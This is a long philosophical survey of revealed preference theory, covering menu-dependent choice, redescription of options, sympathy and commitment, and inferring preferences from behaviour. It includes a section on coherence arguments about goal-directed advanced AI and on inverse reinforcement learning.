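By Theorem 3.3, a menu-independent substitute is impossible exactly when the rule leads to choices that break alpha or gamma. If the person's own wants form a single ranking, his choices can break either condition only if the rule permits an option on some menus and forbids it on others, and only if the rule changes what he takes. A guest who dislikes mangoes can obey the rule for years without breaking alpha, because he wouldn't take a mango anyway.

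Once someone has stated a rule, we can test whether it accounts for the choices. Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids on that menu. For the fruit bowl, the list contains the pair (S, m1). They then ask whether a single relation could explain the choices if we ignore the forbidden options. It can if and only if, on each menu, the chooser takes every permitted option that is revealed at least as good as all the permitted options there. A choice reveals that one option is at least as good as another only if the other was also permitted on the menu where the choice was made.

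Bhattacharyya and colleagues state a simpler requirement for choices under such a norm. If two menus have the same permitted options, the person must choose the same way from both. The guest may take only apples from S, so he must choose from S just as he would from {a1, a2}. If he insists on a1 in one case and on a2 in the other, the rule about last mangoes can't fully explain his choices.

The test has little value if the observer makes up the rule after seeing the choices. Bossert and Suzumura allow a norm to forbid anything, as long as it leaves at least one option on every menu. So if we declare that the norm forbids whatever a person rejected, any choices will pass, even those of a guest who picked his fruit at random. To say that a guest is polite, we need evidence of the rule from somewhere else, such as what he says about it or how the other guests behave.

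Bossert and Suzumura also assume that the chooser never breaks the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues find this implausible, because people usually weigh a norm against other things they care about. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, though he would leave the last pear and good manners forbid taking either. A list of forbidden choices that fitted his behaviour would have to leave out the last mango, so it would no longer match what good manners forbid. A menu-dependent ranking describes him better, because it allows rudeness to count against taking the mango without ruling it out.

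## Can redescribing the options always restore consistency?

Economists' standard reply to Sen's cases is to redescribe the options. The polite guest took an apple when the bowl held one mango and a mango when it held two. If we list "the last mango" and "a mango when another is left" as different options, his choices no longer violate alpha, because he didn't reject in one case what he chose in the other. Brandt and Harrenstein give this reply in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*. They say redefining the alternatives can usually remove the context-dependence in Sen's examples, so they treat the assumption that context makes no difference as a modelling choice.

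This works for the guest, but it would work just as well for someone who chose at random.

### Options that appear only once

Suppose we add the menu to the description of every option, so that x becomes either "x from {x, y}" or "x from {x, y, z}". Then no option appears on more than one menu. Alpha and WARP only restrict choices when different menus share options, so no choices can violate either condition.

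Only six of the 24 ways to choose from the four menus of a, b and c satisfied alpha. The new descriptions turn the three options into nine, and all 24 ways now satisfy it. A utility function that gives 1 to each of the four options the person took and 0 to the other five represents her choices, and it would do so even if she had made them by rolling dice.

Sen's defenders can reply that if every redescription is allowed, alpha can be kept but no longer excludes anything. Allowing only some redescriptions means deciding which, and that requires the kind of external reference Sen described. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* reports a similar warning from the philosopher John Broome, that describing outcomes more and more finely can make the requirements of rationality vacuous.

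The new descriptions also create comparisons that no offered choice can test. No bowl can contain both "the last mango" and "a mango when another is left", so the guest can never choose between them. We could ask him which he would rather have, but his answer would be a different kind of evidence from a choice.

### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's own solution, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to limit how finely we may divide the options. In one of his examples, Maurice is planning a holiday. Offered two options at a time, he chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay.

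These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice can say that staying at home is a different option in each case. He then has four options, which he ranks as follows, from best to worst:

- staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
- Rome
- mountaineering
- staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If cowardice is a good reason to think less of a holiday at home, Maurice has four options and his preferences are consistent. Otherwise he has three options and his preferences are intransitive. Under this rule, transitivity again rules out some preferences. Suppose someone else has a cycle like Maurice's, and his only explanation is that the brochure for Rome was stapled on one occasion and glued on the other. "Rome, stapled" doesn't count as a separate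 option, so his preferences are still inconsistent.

The cost is that we must now judge which preferences are reasonable before we can test whether they are consistent. Broome used this to argue against a view that philosophers call moderate Humeanism, which accepts any set of preferences as rational if it is coherent. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, every set of preferences is coherent, so the Humean's only requirement excludes nothing.
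2. To stop this, we have to hold that some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference.
3. It is then irrational to prefer one outcome to another because of such a difference, whatever else a person prefers.
4. But a moderate Humean doesn't think that any single preference can be irrational by itself.

In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) thinks this argument has some force but does not refute moderate Humeanism. He argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent. On this view, Maurice has four options if cowardice matters to him, and nobody has to decide whether it should matter.

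Mamou's answer doesn't require us to judge Maurice's concerns, but we still need to know what they are. Someone who saw only his three choices couldn't tell whether he was worried about cowardice or just muddled. Asking him would help, although a person who wanted to seem consistent could invent a concern afterwards.

Theorists also use redescription to defend conditions on choices under risk. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximize expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by probability. A defender can replace "nothing" in the first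 gamble with "nothing, after turning down a certain million", which is plausibly worse because it is disappointing. That may describe many people correctly, but a theorist who adds disappointment wherever the choices don't fit can protect the theory from any evidence. Baccelli and Mongin discuss redescription in Sen's cases, in Allais's problem and in a related puzzle about unknown probabilities, and conclude that there is "no easy way out".

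### Keeping reasons separate from options

We could record the chooser's reasons separately instead of changing the list of options. Bossert and Suzumura do this by listing the options a norm forbids on each menu. They also consider a version, suggested by a referee, that compares acts of the form "choosing x from S" by how well they conform to the norm. These acts are the same menu-specific options as before, but here they serve only to state the norm. The person's preferences still concern x and y as ordinarily described, so choices from different menus can still conflict.

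An option is connected to another if a chain of revealed preferences leads from the first to the second, counting only comparisons with options that the norm permitted at the time. Bossert and Suzumura prove that a ranking can explain the choices if and only if, on every menu, the person accepts each permitted option that is connected to all the permitted options on that menu. If the norm forbids nothing, this becomes the classical theory.

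We can't always work out a norm from the person's own preferences. Bossert and Suzumura make this point against the rule Baigent and Gaertner studied, under which a person avoids the single best option. If the bowl contains one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples would have to take the orange under this rule. But politeness doesn't require this, because everyone else at the table may prefer oranges.

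Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence*, describe reasons in terms of properties. On their account, a person pays attention to only some properties of the options and chooses the option she likes best based on those properties. A property may belong to the option itself or depend on the context.

In an example from Sen, a government bans every newspaper except its own. A reader who would have picked the government paper from a full newsstand now refuses to buy it. If we count buying nothing as an option, she violates alpha. But we can explain her choice by a property the paper acquired through the ban, being the only one the government allows. She may have disliked that property all along.

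Dietrich and List can also explain framing. When a surgeon mentions deaths instead of survivors, the operation's properties stay the same, but the patient may notice different ones. So the context can change a choice either by changing an option's properties or by changing which of them the person notices.

Properties can appear in new combinations, so this kind of explanation can predict choices that nobody has observed. If the reader objects to censorship, she will probably also refuse to listen to the only radio station the government allows. We could not predict that refusal from a utility function defined only on menu-specific newspapers.

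The prediction could be wrong, which is an advantage. Perhaps she dislikes having only one paper to choose from, whatever the cause. We could test this by watching her in a country with no ban, at a kiosk that has sold out of every paper except the government's. She should buy it if her objection is to censorship, and refuse it if she dislikes having no choice.

An explanation that appeals to the properties of the options can still be empty, because a theorist who counts "being what the chooser takes from this menu" as a property can explain any choices. An explanation is more convincing if it uses a few properties that we have independent reason to think the chooser cares about, and if the same properties predict what she chooses from new menus.

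### How many orderings does an explanation need?

Kalai and colleagues keep the original options and count how many orderings it takes to explain every choice. One ordering is enough if the choices satisfy alpha. If every menu needs its own ordering, the explanation only repeats the data.

To see why N − 1 orderings are always enough for N options, pick an option b that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, write down an ordering that puts that option first and b second. If she chooses something other than b from a menu, the ordering that starts with her choice explains it. If she chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the ordering that starts with a missing option ranks b above everything else on the menu.

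When the number of options, N, is large, fewer than N − 1 orderings are rarely enough to account for a person's choices. Kalai and colleagues show that if N − 2 were enough, there would be two options, a and b, that never come first in any of the orderings, and a set T, containing at most half of the other options, such that the person never chooses a from a menu that includes a, b and all of T. When N is large, there are so many such menus that someone choosing at random would almost certainly choose a from at least one of them. With 20 options, their bound implies that fewer than 19 orderings could account for fewer than one in 500 choice functions.

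The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices can grow even when the person's reasons don't. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake has a single reason, but explaining her choices takes two rankings when there are four slices, three when there are eight and ten when there are a thousand.

Kalai and colleagues also consider a voter who places N candidates on a scale from left to right and always chooses the middle one when the number on offer is odd. This rule is simple to state, but explaining her choices takes more than N − 6√N orderings, which is over 9,400 for 10,000 candidates. By this measure, she looks almost as disorderly as someone choosing at random. A more natural explanation is that she balances two opposite considerations each time. The method can't express this, because it explains each choice by a single ordering.

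The count can also be lower than the number of motives someone has. Suppose a shopper buys the most ethical coffee available if its ethical rating is above a certain level, and otherwise buys the tastiest. She has two motives, but one ordering represents all her choices. It puts the coffees above that level first, ranked by ethical rating, and then the rest, ranked by taste.

Kalai and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where we know only the choices. If we know that the cake eater worries about looking greedy, they think the description of her options should include that, even if a few orderings would fit her choices. They would also correct a description that leaves out someone's motives even when her choices satisfy alpha.

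They give another reason not to rely on the number of orderings alone. Their explanation of the diner who switches to steak when frogs' legs are on the menu uses two orderings, and it is convincing partly because a simple rule determines when each applies. If the diner switched between the same two orderings on an arbitrary list of menus, the number would still be two, but we would have much less reason to believe the explanation.

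### A utility for every history

The same problem arises in a debate about advanced AI systems. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent should maximize expected utility, because otherwise it follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people conclude that a very capable AI system, which would presumably notice such mistakes, must be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it consistently acts to bring about certain outcomes.

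Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. Suppose we know an agent's policy, which is the action it would take after every possible history of events. We can define a utility function that gives 1 to an action if the policy would take it after that history, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets 1 at every step, which is the most it could get, so it maximizes this utility function.

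AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* contains a simpler version of the argument. We can always suppose that the agent values the history that actually occurred more than any other, for instance by giving it a utility of 1 and every other history 0. As with menus, the agent never gets a chance to choose differently, because a complete history happens only once.

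Raiffa's Mr Jones paid to trade properties in a circle. If he cares only about which property he owns and how much money he has, he wasted his money. But if his utility depends on the whole history, he may like owning each property in turn enough to pay for it.

Shah gives several examples of agents that maximize a utility function of this kind without having goals in the ordinary sense. One is a robot that constantly twitches, and another always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A. They would be hard to exploit, because they don't seem to want anything they could lose.

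He recognises that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem restricts how someone with consistent preferences over outcomes should choose between lotteries. But if an outcome is a whole history, and the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, the theorem requires only that its preferences be transitive, and we can always construct transitive preferences that fit what it did.

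### Outcomes and simple functions

One response is to allow only utility functions that depend on outcomes, such as the state of the world at a particular time. Mr Jones's trades are then a mistake, since he ends up with the same property and less money. Shah accepts that the theorem is more interesting when outcomes are states of the world, but he points out that such functions can't capture everything we care about. For example, a person may care about having kept a promise, which is a fact about the past. Shah also points out that we have no general reason to assume an AI system would have a utility function of this kind.

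So this restriction is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it needs its own support, which might come from how developers train the system. If they reward it only for finishing tasks, and it learns to finish them by many different routes, we have some reason to think that its behaviour depends on outcomes. Shah's argument is compatible with this. He denies only that intelligence alone implies goals, and he treats separately the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

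Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence can push agents towards goal-directed behaviour even if it doesn't guarantee such behaviour. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about some outcomes. If its inconsistent choices prevent it from getting things it wants, it has a reason to correct them, and it will then pursue those outcomes more effectively. The twitching robot has no such reason because it doesn't care about any outcomes.

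Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One way to look for that connection is to check whether a goal is simpler than the behaviour it describes. Writing down Shah's utility function for an arbitrary policy requires writing down the whole policy, so the function is no shorter than a description of the behaviour. By contrast, "win the game" is a very short description of what a chess program achieves, and together with the rules of chess it helps us predict thousands of moves.

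Shah expects an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function would have to be relatively simple. But a simple utility function doesn't always make an agent goal-directed. An agent that always takes actions starting with the letter A has a simple one, which gives 1 to those actions and 0 to all others. To exclude this agent, we also have to require that utility depend on what the actions bring about.

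Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, suggests that finding a formal model of how an advanced AI system makes decisions is sometimes less important than finding out what goals, if any, it is likely to develop. Experiments can help identify those goals. Suppose a robot goes down the same corridor to its charger every evening. A utility function that gives 1 to the histories we have seen and 0 to all others fits its behaviour perfectly, but if we block the corridor, every history that could follow gets 0, so the function predicts nothing. If the robot's goal is to reach the charger, we should expect it to look for another route. If it keeps driving into the barrier even though another route is open and it has the means to find it, reaching the charger is probably not its goal.

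## Can consistent choices hide what the chooser wants?

Someone whose choices violate alpha may still be pursuing a steady aim, as the polite guest is. Conversely, a person's choices may satisfy every consistency condition, so that a utility function represents them, while she values something quite different from what the function seems to describe. Sen argued this twenty years before he questioned the consistency conditions.

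### Acting as if one cared

*Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets six. A prisoner therefore serves less time by confessing, whether his partner stays silent (no time instead of one year) or confesses (six years instead of ten). So if each wants only to shorten his own sentence, both confess and serve six years, when they could have served one by staying silent.

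Suppose both prisoners stay silent. An observer who assumes that people choose what they prefer can easily find a preference that fits. If each prisoner wants to keep the total number of years as low as possible, silence is best whatever his partner does. It makes the total two years instead of ten if his partner is silent, and ten instead of twelve if his partner talks.

Sen pointed out that each prisoner may care only about himself but obey a moral code that forbids informing on a partner. The prisoners then act as if they cared about each other, and both serve less time than two prisoners who pursue their own interests. This gives a society a reason to teach the code.

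A prisoner who always stays silent is perfectly consistent, whether he is following a code against informing or cares about his partner, so tests of consistency can't distinguish the two motives. Offering him a different choice might. Suppose the governor offers to let one prisoner serve an extra year so that his partner serves three fewer. He would accept if he wanted to minimise their total years in prison, but would have no reason to if he merely refused to inform. However, the observer would have to suspect that he was following a code before she thought of offering this choice.

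The same paper discusses Buridan's ass, which stands between two haystacks, cannot decide which is better, and starves. Eating from either would have been better than starving. If it had eaten from the left one, a revealed preference theorist would have concluded that it considered that haystack at least as good as the other, even though the ass in Sen's version of the story has reached no such view.

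Having no view is different from being indifferent. An indifferent ass considers the haystacks equally good, so an extra handful of hay on one side should make it choose that side. If one haystack is bigger and the other fresher, an ass that can't compare them may still be unable to choose after we add the handful. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested using such small bonuses to detect indifference. Danan develops the idea formally in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, and distinguishes the preferences that describe an agent's choices from those that describe her tastes.

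Adding a small bonus to one option doesn't always distinguish preference from indecision. If the ass still takes the left haystack after a handful of hay is added to the right one, it may prefer the left one, or it may turn left whenever it can't decide. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’*, grants that contemporary revealed preference theory partly escapes Sen's criticism, but argues that it can hardly accommodate incomplete preferences like these.

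### Sympathy and commitment

The silent prisoners obeyed a code without caring about each other. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) calls the two motives sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that affects your own welfare. Commitment is acting on a principle or duty even when the act doesn't serve your own welfare or goals. If hearing about torture makes you feel ill, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you try to stop it because you think torture is wrong, you act from commitment. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists narrow self-interest as the third motivation in Sen's argument.

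Sen considered action based on sympathy egoistic in a sense, because the helper's own welfare is at stake. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason for the choice, not in the welfare the chooser expects from it. On this view, we cannot identify commitment by checking whether someone expects to end up worse off. Two donors may each give £50 and expect to feel better afterwards, though one gives in order to feel better and the other gives because she thinks she should, and would do so even if it made her miserable.

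Sen's broader definition of commitment covers the second donor. An act can be a commitment even if it is best for the person's welfare, as long as she would still have done it in some situation where it wasn't. So the donors may behave identically until such a situation arises. An observer could try to create one, for example by offering both donors a pleasant distraction that would make them forget the charity's appeal. The first donor might well take the distraction and keep her £50.

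Another of Sen's examples concerns two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy asks the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first boy says this is unfair because he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first boy got the small one, so he has nothing to complain about.

If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, his friend's reply is a good one, because he has the outcome he would have chosen. Sen took the complaint to show that the boy would have acted from commitment, following a rule of good manners that his friend broke. Peacock describes the boy as following a norm, and reports that the economist Geoffrey Brennan doubts that the story demonstrates commitment. The doubt is reasonable, because the boy may just have hoped that his friend would politely leave him the large apple. He would have made the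 same choice from sympathy or from commitment, and Sen's evidence for commitment is that he complained.

Commitment can therefore lead someone to knowingly choose an option that is worse for her than another she could have had, which Sen calls counter-preferential choice. Standard theory leaves no room for this because it assumes that one ranking describes a person's interests, her welfare, her opinion of what she should do, and her actual choices. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog essay on the paper, quotes Sen's concession that a person with only one ranking is rational in the narrow sense of "revealing no inconsistencies in his choice behavior". But Sen thought that anyone who never needed to distinguish his welfare from his duties, or either from his choices, must be a bit of a fool.

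John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one for her ethical preferences and one for her subjective ones. As the essay explains, this doesn't tell us what she should do when they conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. Suppose Ruth has a sick aunt and a free afternoon, and could rank her options in three ways:

| Basis of the ranking | Best | Second | Worst |
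|---|---|---|---|
| Her own comfort | Stay at home | Phone | Visit |
| Her feelings, including sympathy | Phone | Stay at home | Visit |
| What she thinks she owes her aunt | Visit | Phone | Stay at home |

Ruth phones whenever she can, and when the telephone is out of order, she stays at home instead of visiting. The second ranking fits all her choices, but she would rather be someone who acts on the third, and she is glad that she doesn't act on the first. Someone content with the second ranking would make the same choices.

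Ruth's dissatisfaction might show if we offered her other choices. For example, she could buy a non-refundable train ticket a week in advance to make herself visit. But people also buy such tickets because they are cheaper, so even this choice would need interpretation.

### Whose goals?

In later work Sen separated three assumptions that economists often make together:

- A person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
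- Her only goal is her own welfare.
- Each of her choices serves her own goals.

Sympathy violates the first assumption, and a campaigner who sacrifices her comfort for a cause violates the second. Sen claimed that commitment can violate the third as well. In one of his examples, an airline passenger with a window seat pulls down the blind because the man beside her wants to play a computer game. She has been enjoying the sunshine, and she considers the game silly and doesn't think it will do him any good. She lowers the blind because she thinks he should be free to pursue his own aims.

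The philosopher Philip Pettit objects that a person can act intentionally only in pursuit of her own goals. He accepts that other people's goals can modify hers. If she considers her neighbour's wishes and decides to help him, helping him has become one of her goals. Pettit finds it much harder to understand how the neighbour's goal could displace hers, so that she acts on it without adopting it.

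Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, raises a similar objection to the idea that people can choose against their preferences. He thinks economists should use "preference" to mean a person's overall comparison of her options, one that takes into account everything that matters to her choice. On this definition, a duty affects what she does by affecting what she prefers. If the passenger thinks courtesy matters more than sunshine, she prefers to pull down the blind. Hausman keeps the distinction between sympathy and commitment, but treats them as different reasons for having a preference.

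Hausman's proposal makes it easier to use the word consistently. Pettit is probably right that the passenger has some goal, such as being considerate, but her neighbour playing his game isn't one of her goals. If it were, she would lend him her charger when his battery ran out, or be disappointed when he fell asleep. Sen makes this clear by describing her as accepting a limit on how she pursues her goals. Someone who prefers Pettit's language can make the same prediction by stating the passenger's goal carefully.

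The two sides disagree about what to call her motive, but neither thinks her choice shows it. On Hausman's broad definition, the choice may show that she prefers the blind down, but that preference could come from courtesy, affection, fear of an argument or a dislike of bright light. If the man moved to another seat, what she did next would depend on which of these motives she had.

### What a choice leaves unranked

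A choice shows which option the chooser ranked first on a menu, but not how she ranked the others. Theorem 3.1 in Sen's 1997 paper depends on this. If a person's preferences are menu-independent, her choice function must be too, but the theorem shows that a menu-independent choice function can also come from preferences that change with the menu.

For example, Nadia has a free evening and may be able to go to a friend's party (x), go to the cinema (y) or work late (z). She goes to the party whenever she can. If there is no party, she would rather see a film than work. But if she is invited to the party, she ranks working late above the cinema, because skipping the party to watch a film would insult her friend.

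| Menu | Her ranking, best first | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Party, cinema, work | Party, work, cinema | Party |
| Party, cinema | Party, cinema | Party |
| Party, work | Party, work | Party |
| Cinema, work | Cinema, work | Cinema |

Her choices satisfy alpha and gamma, and the ranking x, y, z reproduces all of them. It also puts the cinema above work when she has an invitation, which is wrong because her ranking of those two options depends on the menu. This dependence never affects what she does, because she always ranks the party first.

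We can't find this out by cancelling the party, because Nadia's going to the cinema would then no longer insult anyone. We would have to ask her, or see how she reacts if somebody else declines the invitation on her behalf and makes an excuse. The number of rankings that fit a single choice grows quickly with the number of options. If there are ten, her choice shows which one she ranks first, but the other nine could be in any of 362,880 orders. Her choices from smaller menus would show how she ranks those nine when the first is missing. To conclude that she ranks them the same way when it is present, we have to assume that her preferences are menu-independent.

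### A bet on rain

So far the choosers have known what their options were, but Hausman emphasises that choices also depend on beliefs. In his example, Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. He doesn't prefer death to life with her, but his choice appears to show that he does if we list the options actually open to him, which included a life with Juliet.

To correct the menu, we need to know what Romeo believed. When an option's outcome depends on uncertain events, economists try to infer beliefs from choices too, but different combinations of beliefs and values can then explain the same choices.

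Suppose Ella can have one of two free tickets. One pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays £10 if it doesn't. She takes the ticket for rain. She may think rain is more likely than not, or she may value the money more if it rains. For example, if she runs an ice-cream van and earns nothing on wet days, £10 might be worth twice as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. If we count the worth of £10 on a dry day as 1, and she gives rain a probability of 0.4, then the ticket for rain is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to her and the other is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she takes the ticket for rain even though she thinks a dry day is more likely.

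The ratio of 0.8 to 0.6 is 4 to 3. If money were worth the same to her in any weather and she gave rain a probability of 4/7, the tickets would be worth 4/7 and 3/7, which is also 4 to 3. The following combinations all have this ratio:

| Probability she gives to rain | Worth of £1 in rain, if £1 is worth 1 on a dry day |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 2 |
| 4/7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 |

Offering Ella more tickets wouldn't show which of the four versions she is. Suppose each extra pound in a given kind of weather is worth as much to her as the last. The value to her of a ticket that pays £a in rain and £b otherwise is then a times the probability of rain times the worth of a pound in rain, plus b times the probability of no rain times the worth of a pound when it doesn't rain. Her ranking of tickets depends only on the ratio between the two products of probability and worth, which is the same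 in every row. All four versions of Ella therefore rank these tickets the same way, and all are perfectly consistent.

Theorists who infer a single set of probabilities from bets, as Savage did, assume that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. That is often reasonable, but Ella's choices can't confirm it, so we would need other evidence. If she has just read a forecast that gives a 40 per cent chance of rain, the second row becomes more plausible. We could also insure the van against wet days and offer her the tickets again. If she now takes the other ticket, she probably chose the first because she would need the money if it rained, assuming that the insurance didn't change her opinion about the weather.

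### Good plans and bad ones

Romeo reasoned well enough, given what he believed and wanted. But people also forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, so what they do may not be the best way to get what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is can infer about what that person wants. The problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where a computer program estimates a person's goals from their behaviour, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally apart from random mistakes.

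Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, p, contains all the agent's skills and biases, and turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. A planner and a reward function fit a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never occur, so she can't learn anything more by watching.

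Suppose Tom eats a biscuit every afternoon. The following pairs all fit:

| What Tom wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Biscuits | He does what gets him most of what he wants |
| To give up biscuits | He plans well but gives in to temptation at four o'clock |
| Nothing | He follows a routine regardless of what he wants |
| To avoid biscuits | He does what gets him least of what he wants |

Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. The last row uses a more systematic method, which negates both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. So for every pair that fits, another fits equally well in which the agent wants exactly the opposite and acts against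 what it wants.

The natural response, choosing the simplest explanation, does little to show whether a chess program's goal is to win or to lose. In the earlier debate about coherence, "win the game" seemed a good description of the program's goal because it was much shorter than a list of moves. But the description also needs a planner that finds good moves. "Lose the game", with a planner that finds the worst moves for its goal, predicts the same play and is almost exactly as short.

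Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The measure depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any chosen pair very short, so they consider only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Their argument then has three main steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
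2. A short program can turn the policy into a useless pair, such as the one in which Tom wants nothing and follows a routine. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. The pair that matches human judgement is probably more complex, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail.

They illustrate the third step with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A good account of these people would have to specify how strong this bias was and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which people disagree about. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in Allais's problem were rational, the answers differed, and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument.

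The first two steps have proofs, but the third is a conjecture. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that Occam's razor may be sufficient. The conjecture looks like the weakest part of the argument. Tom's wants and his way of planning presumably produced his behaviour, so the shortest program for his policy might represent them. The useless pairs would then be no simpler than the right one. But simplicity still wouldn't exclude the pair with the opposite reward, which is about as simple as the right one in any case.

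We could exclude that pair by saying that wanting something partly means tending to pursue it. Then no one could want the opposite of everything she pursued. This seems right, but we are assuming it rather than learning it by watching Tom. It also leaves open whether Tom likes biscuits or is trying to give them up.

This doesn't matter for prediction, since Tom will eat the biscuit either way. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, draws a comparison with physics, where we can use whichever we like of several theories that always make the same predictions. With preferences, the difference matters when we want to help. If Tom likes biscuits we should fill the jar, and if he is trying to give them up we should hide it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to the case where a helper assumes nothing about Tom's rationality. Whatever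 the helper does, some reward function that fits Tom's behaviour would make the loss, compared with the best possible action, at least half the worst possible loss.

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what they call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone. When Tom says he wishes he ate fewer biscuits, most of us believe him. But saying so is also an action, so it is part of the policy we are trying to explain. It is evidence that he wants to eat fewer biscuits only if we assume that he is fairly honest and knows what he wants.

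Another approach is to learn how someone plans from tasks where we already know what he wants. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated agents that had biases such as short-sightedness. Learning how the agents planned could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but it required an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. With a real person, we would also have to assume that he plans the same way in tasks where we don't know what he wants, and someone who thinks ten moves ahead at chess may not plan ahead when he eats.

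## Must a preference be more than a pattern in choices?

Tom may like biscuits or be trying to give them up, and the silent prisoners may care about each other or merely obey a code. An economist can accept this and reply that it doesn't matter for her work, which is to predict what people choose. If "preference" only names a pattern in choices, there is no preference behind the choices for anyone to be wrong about.

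Behaviourism about preference is the view that a preference is only a pattern in choices, while mentalism holds that it is a mental state that helps to cause them. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) distinguishes behaviourism from two other things economists call revealed preference theory: a set of methods for deriving utility functions from choices, and the rule that choices are the only evidence economists should use. Someone could accept either without holding any view about what a preference is. Behaviourism in economics is narrower than the old psychological doctrine, and an economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her tastes.

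### Leaving the mind to psychologists

The best-known defence is by Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They were answering neuroeconomists, who wanted to test and improve economic theories with measurements of the brain. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An economic model of a person's decisions makes claims only about what she chooses from which menus.
2. To say that she maximizes utility is to say that her choices fit a certain pattern.
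3. So facts about her brain or her feelings can't refute the model if it gets her choices right.

Econlib (2006) accepts that evidence about one subject can't refute a claim about an unrelated one, just as no study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

"The Case for Mindless Economics" does let economists take ideas from psychology, as the blog essay *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out. Gul and Pesendorfer, who wrote the paper, had done so in their earlier work on temptation. Suppose a dieter will order salad wherever she eats, but pays a little extra to book a restaurant that serves no cake. Her choice of restaurant is evidence that cake tempts her, although she never eats any. Behaviourism is most persuasive in cases like this, because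 a hidden motive that matters to economics should affect some choice, and economists can look for that choice.

The game theorist Ken Binmore defends the same reading of utility. He thinks it is a fallacy to say that someone chose tea because it had the higher utility for her, since the theorist gave tea the higher number because she chose it. Likewise, if the numbers in a prisoner's dilemma summarise what the prisoners would choose, then two prisoners who would stay silent whatever their partners did are not in a prisoner's dilemma, however long their prison terms. This is correct as an account of what the numbers mean, but it leaves out Sen's question of why the prisoners stay silent.

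Treating preferences as patterns in choices also seems to stop economists from explaining choices by preferences. If a preference for soup is just a habit of choosing soup, "she chose soup because she preferred it" means only that she chose soup because she habitually chooses it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, we explain facts by showing that many of them follow from a few patterns. For example, one ranking of ten dishes can account for someone's choices from over a thousand menus. This is a real gain in understanding, but a cook couldn't use it to find out what would make that person order something else.

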